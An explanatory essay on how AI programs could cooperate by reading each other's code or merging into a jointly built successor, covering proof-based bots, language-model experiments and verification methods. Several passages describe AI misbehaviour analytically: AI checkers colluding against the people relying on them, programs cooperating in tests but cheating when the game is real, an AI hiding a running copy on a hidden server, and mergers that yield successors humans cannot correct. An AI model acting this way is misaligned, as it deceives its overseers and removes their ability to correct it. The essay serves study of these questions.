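The argument here relies mainly on the theorem, which has a short proof. Suppose the system proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". We can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then φ is true", and this self-reference avoids an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Now suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove L, and it can also prove that L has a proof, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of φ, so φ is true by our starting assumption. We have shown that if L has a proof, φ is true, which is exactly what L says, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof,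 φ is true, and the system can follow the same reasoning to prove φ.

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as Cousin it, with first showing that two FairBots cooperate. His early write-up, *AI cooperation in practice*, describes two slightly different programs that look for a proof that they will both do the same thing and cooperate if they find one. The write-up follows the proof of Löb's theorem in twelve steps and limits the length of the proofs at each stage. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem with such limits to show that two copies of DUPOC cooperate once *k* is large enough.

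### Why the more trusting program does worse

The argument leads to cooperation because DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Although CUPOD sounds friendlier, two copies of it defect against each other, because the same reasoning now lets each prove that the other will defect.

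Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it for the proof system they use. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. In their system, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs always take opposite actions. Since nobody can cheat DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. With long enough proof limits, the scores in the cap game are as follows, with each row giving that program's own score:

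| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No program can score more than 3 against DUPOC, because DUPOC hands over its cap only to a partner that hands over its own. Two copies of DUPOC are therefore a program equilibrium.

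Duclaux and colleagues proved these outcomes in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't need to trust the agents, but they do need to trust that the definitions describe the intended game.

### What proofs can and can't do

Proof-based programs are much less brittle than CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

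FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets 5.

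For its second proof, that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot will not find a certain proof. That requires proving that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for the second proof, with the consistency of arithmetic added as an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues found that a similar problem returns when proofs are limited in length, because proving that a search of a given length will fail may take a longer proof than the search allows. They had to leave a few match-ups undecided for this reason.

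The amount of computation required is a more basic obstacle. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, too many for any computer to try. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for practical proof software, which searches more efficiently. But if a partner's code is too complicated for a short proof, the search can miss that the partner would cooperate. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to prove things about arbitrary code written by an opponent.

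### Programs that people and language models wrote

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong tested the idea in a tournament where each program could read its opponent's code. Glass reports that the top three programs ignored that code and played at random. The organisers of a follow-up in 2014 gave entrants a safe, built-in way to simulate their opponents. The 2013 result suggests that understanding an arbitrary program is much harder than recognising a partner designed to be understood, though one contest among volunteers can't show that reading code is useless.

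Language models may make this easier because they can read code without having to prove anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes them as "approximate interpreters" of a partner's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing software library, asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates, and ran the programs to check the answers. To keep the models from relying on revealing names, they also tested versions with comments removed and class names replaced, and versions with every name scrambled.

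The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the right answer about 88 per cent of the time on the original programs and 84 per cent on the scrambled ones. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a great deal. For example, it raised the accuracy of Mistral Small, a weaker model, from 40 per cent to 80 per cent on the original programs. Models made more mistakes with programs that used randomness. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

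The cap game can illustrate what such error rates might mean. Suppose Bill's program misjudges its partner 12 per cent of the time, whether the partner is a cheat or a cooperator. If Rose submits an honest program, she averages 2.64, because Bill's program sometimes wrongly keeps his cap. If she submits a cheating one, she averages 1.48. Honesty earns her more as long as the error rate is below two in seven, or about 29 per cent, so a fairly unreliable reader could still sustain cooperation.

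This assumes that the mistakes are accidental, but a cheat would write code that was easy to misread. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test doesn't cover this, because nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool the models. Predicting how a program treats a constant cooperator is also simpler than predicting how it will respond to the reader's own code.

In a second experiment, they had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. The players could then study each other's code and the results before writing new programs. Some players had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin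 Game, in which players move around a grid and can harm each other by collecting coins of the other's colour.

The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't score much higher than those opponents. All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative type, which lost a little to the other two. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if more successful types were copied more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were stable. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers took over.

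These results are limited evidence about the effect of reading code. The programs relied on each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the players could respond to what had already happened. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players settled on simple programs similar to tit-for-tat. Since each pair of programs played ten rounds, the threat of retaliation could sustain much of the cooperation without any code reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also didn't use formal proofs, so their experiment doesn't test FairBot's method.

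### Strategies in plain language

Glass argues that once a language model is interpreting the program, code is unnecessary and players might as well publish a description of their strategy. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Both players publish short documents explaining how they would decide, and a language model reads both and applies the dictator's. Nine strategies played themselves and, in both roles, each other, for a total of 81 decisions. Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 points and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

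The winner, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Strategies that mostly take would win if sharing were not worthwhile, meaning that half the units were worth less than half as much as all of them.

When Mirror meets itself, both sharing and taking fit its rule, as they do for FairBot. Löb's theorem settles the matter for FairBot, but for Mirror the language model chose sharing, partly because Mirror's wording resembled tit-for-tat. When Glass had two other models make the same 81 decisions, they agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of them. The choice seems stable among current models, but the rules of the game don't guarantee it.

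Two of the best strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, refused to share with each other. Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who is generous to cheats, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would exploit an unconditionally generous player. Both share with other cooperators and punish those who always take, but each one's rules also call for punishing the other. Two well-meaning players can therefore read each other's strategies perfectly and still fail to cooperate if they disagree about how to treat a third party.

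Glass's game is small and protected. The model carries out each document as written, so no player can publish a friendly document and then act differently.

### Seeing only part of a partner's program

Real partners rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving Bill's program a probability for each program Rose might have submitted. Bill's program works out which of those candidates it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called caution. If there is a 75 per cent probability that Rose's program would cooperate with Bill's, Bill's program will cooperate at a caution of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

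They tested this with eight programs, including the four in the table above, and payoffs ranked in the same order as the cap game's. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The information came either from how similarly two programs behaved or from how similar their code was. They then looked for equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs became more common.

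Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With information about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough with information about behaviour, and 0.07 was enough with information about code. At a caution of 1, cooperation required complete transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

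The finding comes from eight simple programs, and Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always supports more cooperation. More information can change how the programs behave. Their main results assume one answer to the length problem that left some match-ups undecided. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. They also point out that cooperation isn't always welcome. If two AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, what the game counts as cooperation may be collusion against the people relying on them.

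Information about each other's programs is provably useless to Rose and Bill if each can always replace their own program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other's. The possible outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, so in the cap game both players keep their caps. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a partner that can be examined only by trying it out on test cases. If the program can tell a test from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and still keep the cap when the game is real.

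## Merging by building a successor together

Reading Rose's program tells Bill very little if she can swap it for one that looks the same in every test. He would know more if they had built the program together. Some writers think two AI systems could go further and build one machine to act for both of them, then hand it everything they own. This is an *AI merger*. Writers also call it a value handshake when the machine's goals are a compromise between those of its builders.

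### Why AIs might merge when companies would trade

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but adds *agency costs*, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. These losses continue as long as the merged company does, because people don't take on a company's goals just by working for it.

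Dai thought that AIs could escape this second kind of cost. Two of them could create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and physical assets. The new AI would have no competing interests, so its creators would only need to check it once, as they built it. Trading would still cost AIs about as much as before. Dai therefore suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

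His argument assumes that the new AI keeps pursuing the goals its creators gave it. If those goals could drift, or parts of the new AI could compete with each other, something like agency costs would return.

### Building the successor

In 2009 Dai described the procedure in more detail, using Tim Freeman's idea that one AI could prove to another what code it runs by agreeing to be replaced. Suppose A claims to run a certain program. A and B both watch a new machine being built and see that it runs that program. A then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down, so B no longer needs to know what the old A was running.

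Dai noticed that B could hand its resources to the same machine and shut down too. He called the technology *secure joint construction*, meaning that two AIs build a new machine together, each watching, so that both know what code it runs. A merger would then have four steps:

1. A proposes a program for the successor, B makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
2. They build a machine to run the agreed program, and each monitors the construction.
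3. Each transfers its resources to the new machine.
4. Both shut down.

The procedure does not make the bargaining easier. When another forum member pointed this out, Dai agreed and said he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining. He wanted AIs to be able to enforce their agreements without needing anyone else to punish a breach.

He also thought a new machine would be much easier to check than an existing one. An existing AI controls the hardware its partner wants to examine, so it might display one program while running another. According to *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, an inspector might attach a debugging tool to the AI's processor, copy the contents of its memory, work out from the copy what program is running, and prove that the program has the right properties. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

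A and B can avoid much of this work by building a new machine. They can choose simple hardware, examine each part before installing it, and load a program that both already have. But they still have to understand the program, which would be difficult if its goals were encoded in a neural network that neither could interpret.

### Making it safe to hand everything over

Even if A and B both trust the successor, one of them may have to transfer its resources first, and the other could then keep its own. Scotland faced a similar risk in 1707, when it gave up its Parliament three months before its compensation arrived.

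Dai's solution was to write a fallback rule into the successor. If only one party transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that party would have acted. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both transfer.

In the cap game, Bill and Rose could build a machine that controls the cap of anyone who hands theirs to it. If both do, the machine swaps the caps and each gets 3. If only Rose does, the machine keeps her cap for her. Bill then does best to keep his, and each gets 1, the same as if neither had used the machine. So Rose loses nothing by handing over her cap, and she gains 2 if Bill does the same. They still might not merge, because if Rose is sure that Bill will hold back, she gets 1 either way and has no positive reason to use the machine.

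The fallback rule works only if the successor can tell whether a transfer is complete. A cap is either in the machine or not, but an AI might hand over its factories and keep a copy of itself running on a hidden server. B could inspect the successor perfectly and still miss the copy. Other systems or people loyal to A would also have to accept the successor's authority. Watching the successor being built doesn't remove these dangers, because they come from what A kept back.

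One forum member suggested that the AIs could transfer their resources gradually and visibly, so that neither risked much at any stage. Another replied that if the AIs can protect each instalment from a cheat, they can transfer everything at once just as safely, and if they can't, they still risk losing something. Instalments also don't work for things an AI can't divide, such as its rights and obligations under agreements with outsiders.

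### Why merging allows the same deals as reading code

Dai conjectured that merging and reading each other's code are equally powerful ways for AIs to cooperate. He expected AIs that could all read one another's code to adopt the same decision procedure. Machines that all run the same procedure can be seen as one machine in several places, so the AIs would in effect have merged.

Slepnev and another forum member, who wrote as Benja, worked out a proof for two players. In their merging game, each player submits a plan for what both of them will do and a fallback for itself. If the two plans match, the joint machine carries out the plan. If they don't, each player gets the result of the two fallbacks. A plan can include a lottery, such as "swap the caps if the coin lands heads".

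A deal is stable if neither player can gain by changing its submission alone. Slepnev and Benja found that the stable deals are exactly those that give each player, on average, at least its security value, the payoff it can be sure of. The same is true of program equilibria.

One half of the proof shows that no stable deal can give a player less than its security value, because that player could refuse to match the plan and fall back on its safest strategy. In the game with programs, it could do this by submitting a program that ignores the other program and plays that strategy.

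Conversely, any deal that gives both players at least their security values can be made stable. Both submit it as their plan, and each chooses as its fallback the strategy that minimizes the other's payoff, however much that lowers its own. A player who submits a different plan gets no more than its security value. This relies on the theorem that, in two-player games where players can choose at random between strategies, the most Bill can guarantee himself equals the lowest payoff Rose can hold him to.

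The lotteries take more work when the players don't merge, because two separate programs have to agree on a random result, while a joint machine can make one random choice for both players. In Benja's method, each program includes a random number, say from 0 to 9, and the programs add the two numbers and use the last digit of the total. If Bill chooses his number fairly, every last digit is equally likely, whatever Rose chooses. But Dai pointed out that if Rose sees Bill's number before choosing hers, she can produce any digit she likes. The players therefore have to exchange programs at the same moment or use cryptography to hide their choices.

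### Enforcing an unfair deal

In the cap game, each player's security value is 1. The table gives some lotteries that Bill and Rose could build into a successor:

| Chance that they swap caps | Chance that Rose gets both caps | Chance that both keep their own | Rose's average | Bill's average | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
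| 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 | No |

A split of 4 and 1 is as stable as a split of 3 and 3. The 4 and 1 split gives Bill only what he could have guaranteed himself by keeping his cap, but he can't do better by submitting something else on his own. A stable deal can also be wasteful. The second row is stable too, and it gives Bill half a point more than the 4 and 1 split and Rose the same. Secure joint construction could make any of the first four rows binding, but it gives no reason to choose one over another.

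Bill and Rose might also mislead each other while they are choosing. Suppose B claims that it would be furious to receive less than three quarters of the pooled resources. The claim may begin as a lie, but B could rebuild itself, with A watching, as a machine that really would be furious. Freeman's procedure would prove that the new B has this preference without revealing that B adopted it only to get a better deal. Dai suggested that merging AIs would need to agree on a way to find out each other's original goals, perhaps from records of how each was trained.

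### Choosing the successor's goals

Dai first proposed that the successor should maximise a weighted sum of the two AIs' utility functions. Economists had a strong argument for this. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains that John Harsanyi showed that if the parties agree on how likely each outcome is, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. A successor that didn't maximise such a sum would miss a chance to make at least one of its creators better off without making the other worse off.

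But a policy can be Pareto optimal and still be unacceptable to one side. Suppose A and B pool 100 units of resources. A's goal yields 2 points for each unit spent on it, and B's yields 1. If they fight instead, each will be left with 40 units, worth 80 points to A and 40 to B. Peace saves 20 units, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40 units to fighting.

A successor that weights the two goals equally gets 2 points for every unit it spends on A's goal and only 1 for every unit it spends on B's, so it spends all 100 units on A's goal. Since B would get nothing, B refuses to merge. Giving B's goal more weight doesn't help much, because once B's weight is more than twice A's, the successor spends everything on B's goal and A refuses instead.

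| | Units for A's goal | Units for B's goal | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **They fight** | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| **Equal weights** | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| **B's weight more than double A's** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Even division** | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If B's weight is exactly double A's, the successor is indifferent to how the units are divided. It might divide them evenly, but if a unit began to achieve even slightly more for one goal, the successor would switch all of them to that goal.

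Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed a similar problem less than two months after his first proposal. He imagined one AI that scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another that wants the same for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example if they fought a destructive war or each converted half the universe. A successor that maximised the sum of their scores would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed. If the AIs knew beforehand which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

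In that case, both AIs might accept a coin toss to decide which goal the successor will pursue. This also works for the 100 units. If the successor tosses a fair coin and spends everything on the winner's goal, A expects 100 points and B expects 50, and both do better than by fighting. Slepnev later argued for a general version in which the AIs bargain over the probabilities of different sets of weights and then draw one set at random.

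The loser of the toss would normally have reason to break the agreement, as country A would in Dai's example of the ten-sided die. But in a merger, the loser has already transferred its resources and shut down, so it cannot back out. The coin toss can therefore work between AIs that merge even if it would fail between countries that keep their armies.

Dai thought such cases revealed a limit of standard decision theory. An agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to each of the outcomes, because the value of the toss is an average of their values. Yet A and B need a successor that prefers tossing the coin to choosing either goal. So two agents that are rational by this standard might agree to create a successor that isn't. Slepnev's version reduces this conflict with the theory, because the toss takes place before the successor has settled goals,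 and after the toss it maximises an ordinary weighted sum.

By 2009 Dai had stopped recommending weighted sums for choosing the successor's program. He turned instead to cooperative game theory, which assumes that players can make binding agreements and studies which agreements they would reach. He argued that only a solution of this kind ensures that each AI has enough incentive to merge.

The best-known solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two bargainers' gains over having no deal. If A gets *x* of the 100 units, its gain over fighting is 2(*x* − 40) points and B's is 60 − *x*. The product is largest when *x* is 50, so they divide the units evenly. The split would be the same if A counted twice as many points for each unit, which is useful because two AIs have no common scale for comparing their points.

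Nash's solution still rewards an AI for being dangerous. Suppose A builds weapons that would leave B with only 10 units after a war, while A would still have 40. The product of their gains is now largest when A gets 65 units and B gets 35. A gains 15 units from having the weapons, even though it never uses them. AIs that expect to merge might therefore spend resources on weapons first, unless they can agree on terms before either starts building them.

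Weighted sums work better if each extra unit matters less to an AI than the one before. If each AI's utility is the square root of its points, a successor with equal weights spends about 67 units on A's goal and 33 on B's. That is still too little for B, but raising B's weight to about 1.4 times A's produces an even division. The two sides could then bargain over the weights without needing a coin toss. The severity of the problem depends on whether AIs would value resources this way.

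A remaining objection is that A and B can't foresee every decision their successor will face. A fixed set of weights may turn out to favour one goal in almost every decision, and nothing in the successor would then protect the other goal. Some AI researchers therefore think merging agents might prefer to keep some separate control and agree on a procedure, as two people do when one cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. This gives up some efficiency, and something would again have to hold the separate parties to the procedure.

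### Partners who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies only if the parties assign the same probabilities to events. Dai gave an example of two AIs that find a locked safe and can pay a dollar to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. If they stay separate, each expects 2.7 from trying its own guess, so it tries. If they merge into an AI with the average of their beliefs, that AI gives each guess a probability of only 45 per cent, so it expects 1.35 from trying one. This is less than the 2 it would get by using the dollar elsewhere, so it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can predict this, so neither agrees to merge.

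Each AI decides whether to merge based on its own beliefs, so neither considers the average an improvement. This is true even though at least one of them is wrong about the combination, and an outsider might find the cautious successor's view more sensible.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what a successor should do instead. The paper is mainly about countries, companies or couples that might share an AI. Critch hoped that making the terms easier to negotiate would give rival countries an alternative to racing to build separate systems. His mathematics applies equally well to two AIs that build a successor.

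In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot's camera will give the cake a red tint and a 10 per cent chance that the tint will be green. Bob reverses these probabilities. Each knows what the other believes, but neither changes their mind.

They could tell the robot to split the cake evenly, which gives each of them 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect 27 (90 per cent of 30) from this bet, and both prefer it to an even split because each is confident of winning.

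A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. Whatever colour it sees, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is less than one third of the total, splits the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is more than two thirds. Even if the robot can break ties according to the colour, at least one of Alice and Bob does worse than under the bet.

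Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal machine has to do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and it must change their weights according to how well each of them predicted what it has observed. At each step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w*₁ is Alice's starting weight, *P*₁ is the probability her beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and *E*₁ is the utility she would expect from the action given those observations. The second term has the same quantities for Bob. If Alice and Bob always assign the same probabilities, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum.

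Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of one half each and the cake looks red. Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she has nine times his weight, and the robot gives her the whole cake.

The shift can be large over a longer period. If Alice's beliefs gave each of ten observations a probability of 60 per cent and Bob's gave each 40 per cent, her weight would end up about 58 times his. Bob agreed to this because he expected to be the better predictor. By the tenth observation he would probably want to leave, so this kind of arrangement needs a bond that holds after one side has lost almost all its influence. A merger might provide one because Bob would no longer exist as a separate party.

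Critch and Russell extended the result and suggested that it could also help people design contracts, treaties and joint ventures. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presented a version of it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Critch acknowledged that the rule leaves several of the earlier problems unsolved. It doesn't guarantee that each party gets more than it could without a deal, because a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal. Alice could also misreport her beliefs, or try to win a higher starting weight by exaggerating what she would get without a deal.

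Critch also assumed that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That is unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, because she should then treat his opinion as evidence. Critch suggested that Alice might accept a lower weight in return for Bob's information, but left the method of exchange for later work.

### Who could merge, and who would be left to check

A later post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that the ability to merge could become an important competitive advantage. He thought that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that such laws would also protect humans.

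Dai also saw a conflict between merging and the aim of some AI safety researchers to build *corrigible* AIs, which allow people to shut them down or change them. Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If the successor is corrigible, a human could rewrite the goals that B bargained for. If it isn't, A has helped to create a machine that people can't correct. Dai concluded that the two could not merge, and that corrigible AIs might therefore lose out to others that combine their resources. His conclusion depends on mergers being possible and valuable, which nobody has yet shown in practice.

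Some minds might be unable to merge by building a successor but still be able to modify themselves. Dai suggested that they could all change their own goals to the same weighted combination. They would remain separate but no longer disagree about what to pursue. One of them might only pretend to change, so he thought they might ask a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement.

As groups of such minds joined together, fewer outsiders would remain to do this job, and when only two groups were left, there would be none. Dai therefore thought that the process might stop before everyone had joined. The difficulty might arise even earlier, with three groups left, because the last outsider would have a reason to prevent the other two from uniting against it, and they would have a reason to doubt its reports.

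Secure joint construction is meant to avoid the problem by having each side do its own checking. The last two AIs could in principle build a successor with nobody else present. They would still need a building site and parts that neither had tampered with, and with no neutral supplier left, each would have to test everything the other brought.

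## How far code and goals can be inspected

Two AIs that merge rely on inspection instead of trust. The inspector only has to catch cheating often enough that an AI expects no gain from cheating, and the cap game shows how often that is.

### How often an inspector has to be right

Suppose Bill inspects Rose's program and keeps his cap if he thinks it will cheat. Let *d* be the chance that he catches a cheating program. If he misses it, Rose gets both caps, worth 5, and if he catches it, she gets 1. She averages 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, by cheating. She gets 3 with an honest program, so she gains nothing by cheating once *d* is at least one half.

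Inspectors also accuse the innocent. Let *f* be the chance that Bill mistakes an honest program for a cheat. Rose's program then hands over her cap and gets nothing back, so honesty is worth only 3(1 − *f*). Cheating doesn't pay if

*d* ≥ (2 + 3*f*)/4.

If Bill raises a false alarm one time in ten, he has to catch 57.5 per cent of cheats. If he accuses honest and cheating programs equally often, *d* equals *f*, and no probability satisfies the condition, however suspicious he is.

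One half is a low bar because there is only one cap to steal. If the prize for undetected cheating is *T* instead of 5, the bar without false alarms is (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1):

| Prize for undetected cheating | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 78% | 81% |
| 100 | 98% | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The larger prizes are closer to the stakes of a merger, in which a successful cheat takes everything its partner had and leaves no partner to retaliate. An inspector good enough for swapping caps could be far from good enough for an irrevocable merger.

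Deterrence also assumes that the other side responds to the odds of being caught. Suppose some partners will cheat regardless, and that Bill gains 2 by merging with an honest partner and loses 100 by merging with a cheat. If one partner in ten is a committed cheat, Bill should merge only if he catches at least 82 per cent of the cheats. If half are, he again needs to catch 98 per cent.

A cheat that can try repeatedly is even harder to stop. An inspector who catches 98 per cent of attempts will probably miss at least one of 35 attempts. A cheat will also aim at whatever the inspector checks worst, so near-certainty about which program is running doesn't make up for a poor understanding of its goals.

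### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

AIs that use secure joint construction can watch their successor being built, but they may still need to check machines that already exist. One method is *hardware attestation*. A chipmaker puts a secret key inside a chip, which uses the key to sign a record of the software it has loaded. Anyone who trusts the chipmaker can check the signature.

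Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves the trust to the chipmaker. The checker relies on the company's keys and firmware, and on nobody being able to extract secrets from the chip by measuring, for example, its timing or power use. Attestation also works only on chips with the required features. Two rival AIs might not have a chipmaker they both trust, especially if one of them designed the chips.

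Another idea is to time the machine. Alice writes a program that unpacks itself in 10 seconds if it runs directly on a known type of chip, and sends it to Carol. If Carol's machine returns the right answer after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the chip would take 20 seconds, Carol is probably running the program directly on that chip, though she could be simulating it on faster chips made in secret.

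Verification between rival states is at a similarly early stage. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presents a design for checking AI computation under an arms-control agreement. He calls it a working draft and invites engineers to find its mistakes.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need for a trusted chipmaker. The owner of a model first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that the owner can't secretly change them. The owner can then prove that those weights produced each output from a given prompt, without revealing the weights to the checker.

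Such proofs have become much cheaper. According to *DiFR* (2025), one general-purpose system took about 2,646 seconds for each token, or word fragment, produced by a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, 4,096 tokens would take four months. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6 cents. He compares it with two other systems:

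| System | Weights in the model | Tokens processed | Proving time | Time per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 30.2 picoseconds |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 0.69 picoseconds |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds | 0.75 picoseconds |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 400.7 billion, with 16.2 billion used per token | 24 batches of 1,024 | 223 seconds | 0.56 picoseconds |

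The systems ran on different chips and prove different things. FlashProve normally checks only the one token that follows each batch, while Sable checks a whole reply. FlashProve also hides the weights, whereas about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them. Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it.

Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because ordinary AI software rounds its arithmetic in ways that vary with the hardware and the workload. Solberg's integer version picks the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time, and scores 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2 for the original. Song considers this a serious flaw, since companies don't serve the integer version. The flaw matters less for a merger, because two AIs could design their successor to use integers from the start.

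Song's alternative is to check random samples of the model's ordinary arithmetic. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering the share that could be skipped to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, with sampling, recording a 7-billion-weight model's computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove it in full. But in a merger, a cheat might need only a small hidden part of the program, which sampling is most likely to miss.

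A full proof far exceeds the required detection rate. Solberg's proof system has an error rate of about one in 10³¹ under his cryptographic assumptions. Song's design is meant to keep a cheat's chance of success below about one in a trillion, even after 2⁶⁴ attempts.

The proof establishes less than a merging AI needs to know. Song points out that a proof shows that the provider has a record of the right computation, but not which machine did what. Rose could prove that an honest program would hand over her cap while a different program controlled the cap. The proof would bind her only if something physical, such as a lock on the cap, responded only to proven outputs, and somebody would then have to inspect the lock.

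### Whether anyone can work out what a program will do

Even if Bill knows exactly which program will run, he still has to work out what it will do. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice published a theorem showing that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The cap game shows why no checker can always tell whether a program will hand over its cap. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first, ignores the result and then hands over the cap. The second program hands over the cap only if the first one finishes, so a checker that always worked could tell us whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do that.

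But Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must give a verdict on every program, and Bill can refuse to deal with programs he doesn't understand. FairBot does this when it defects because it can't find a proof that the other program will cooperate. Refusing raises the false-alarm rate, because some of the programs Bill refuses would have cooperated. Rose can avoid a false alarm by writing a program that is easy to analyse, and she has good reason to if she wants the deal.

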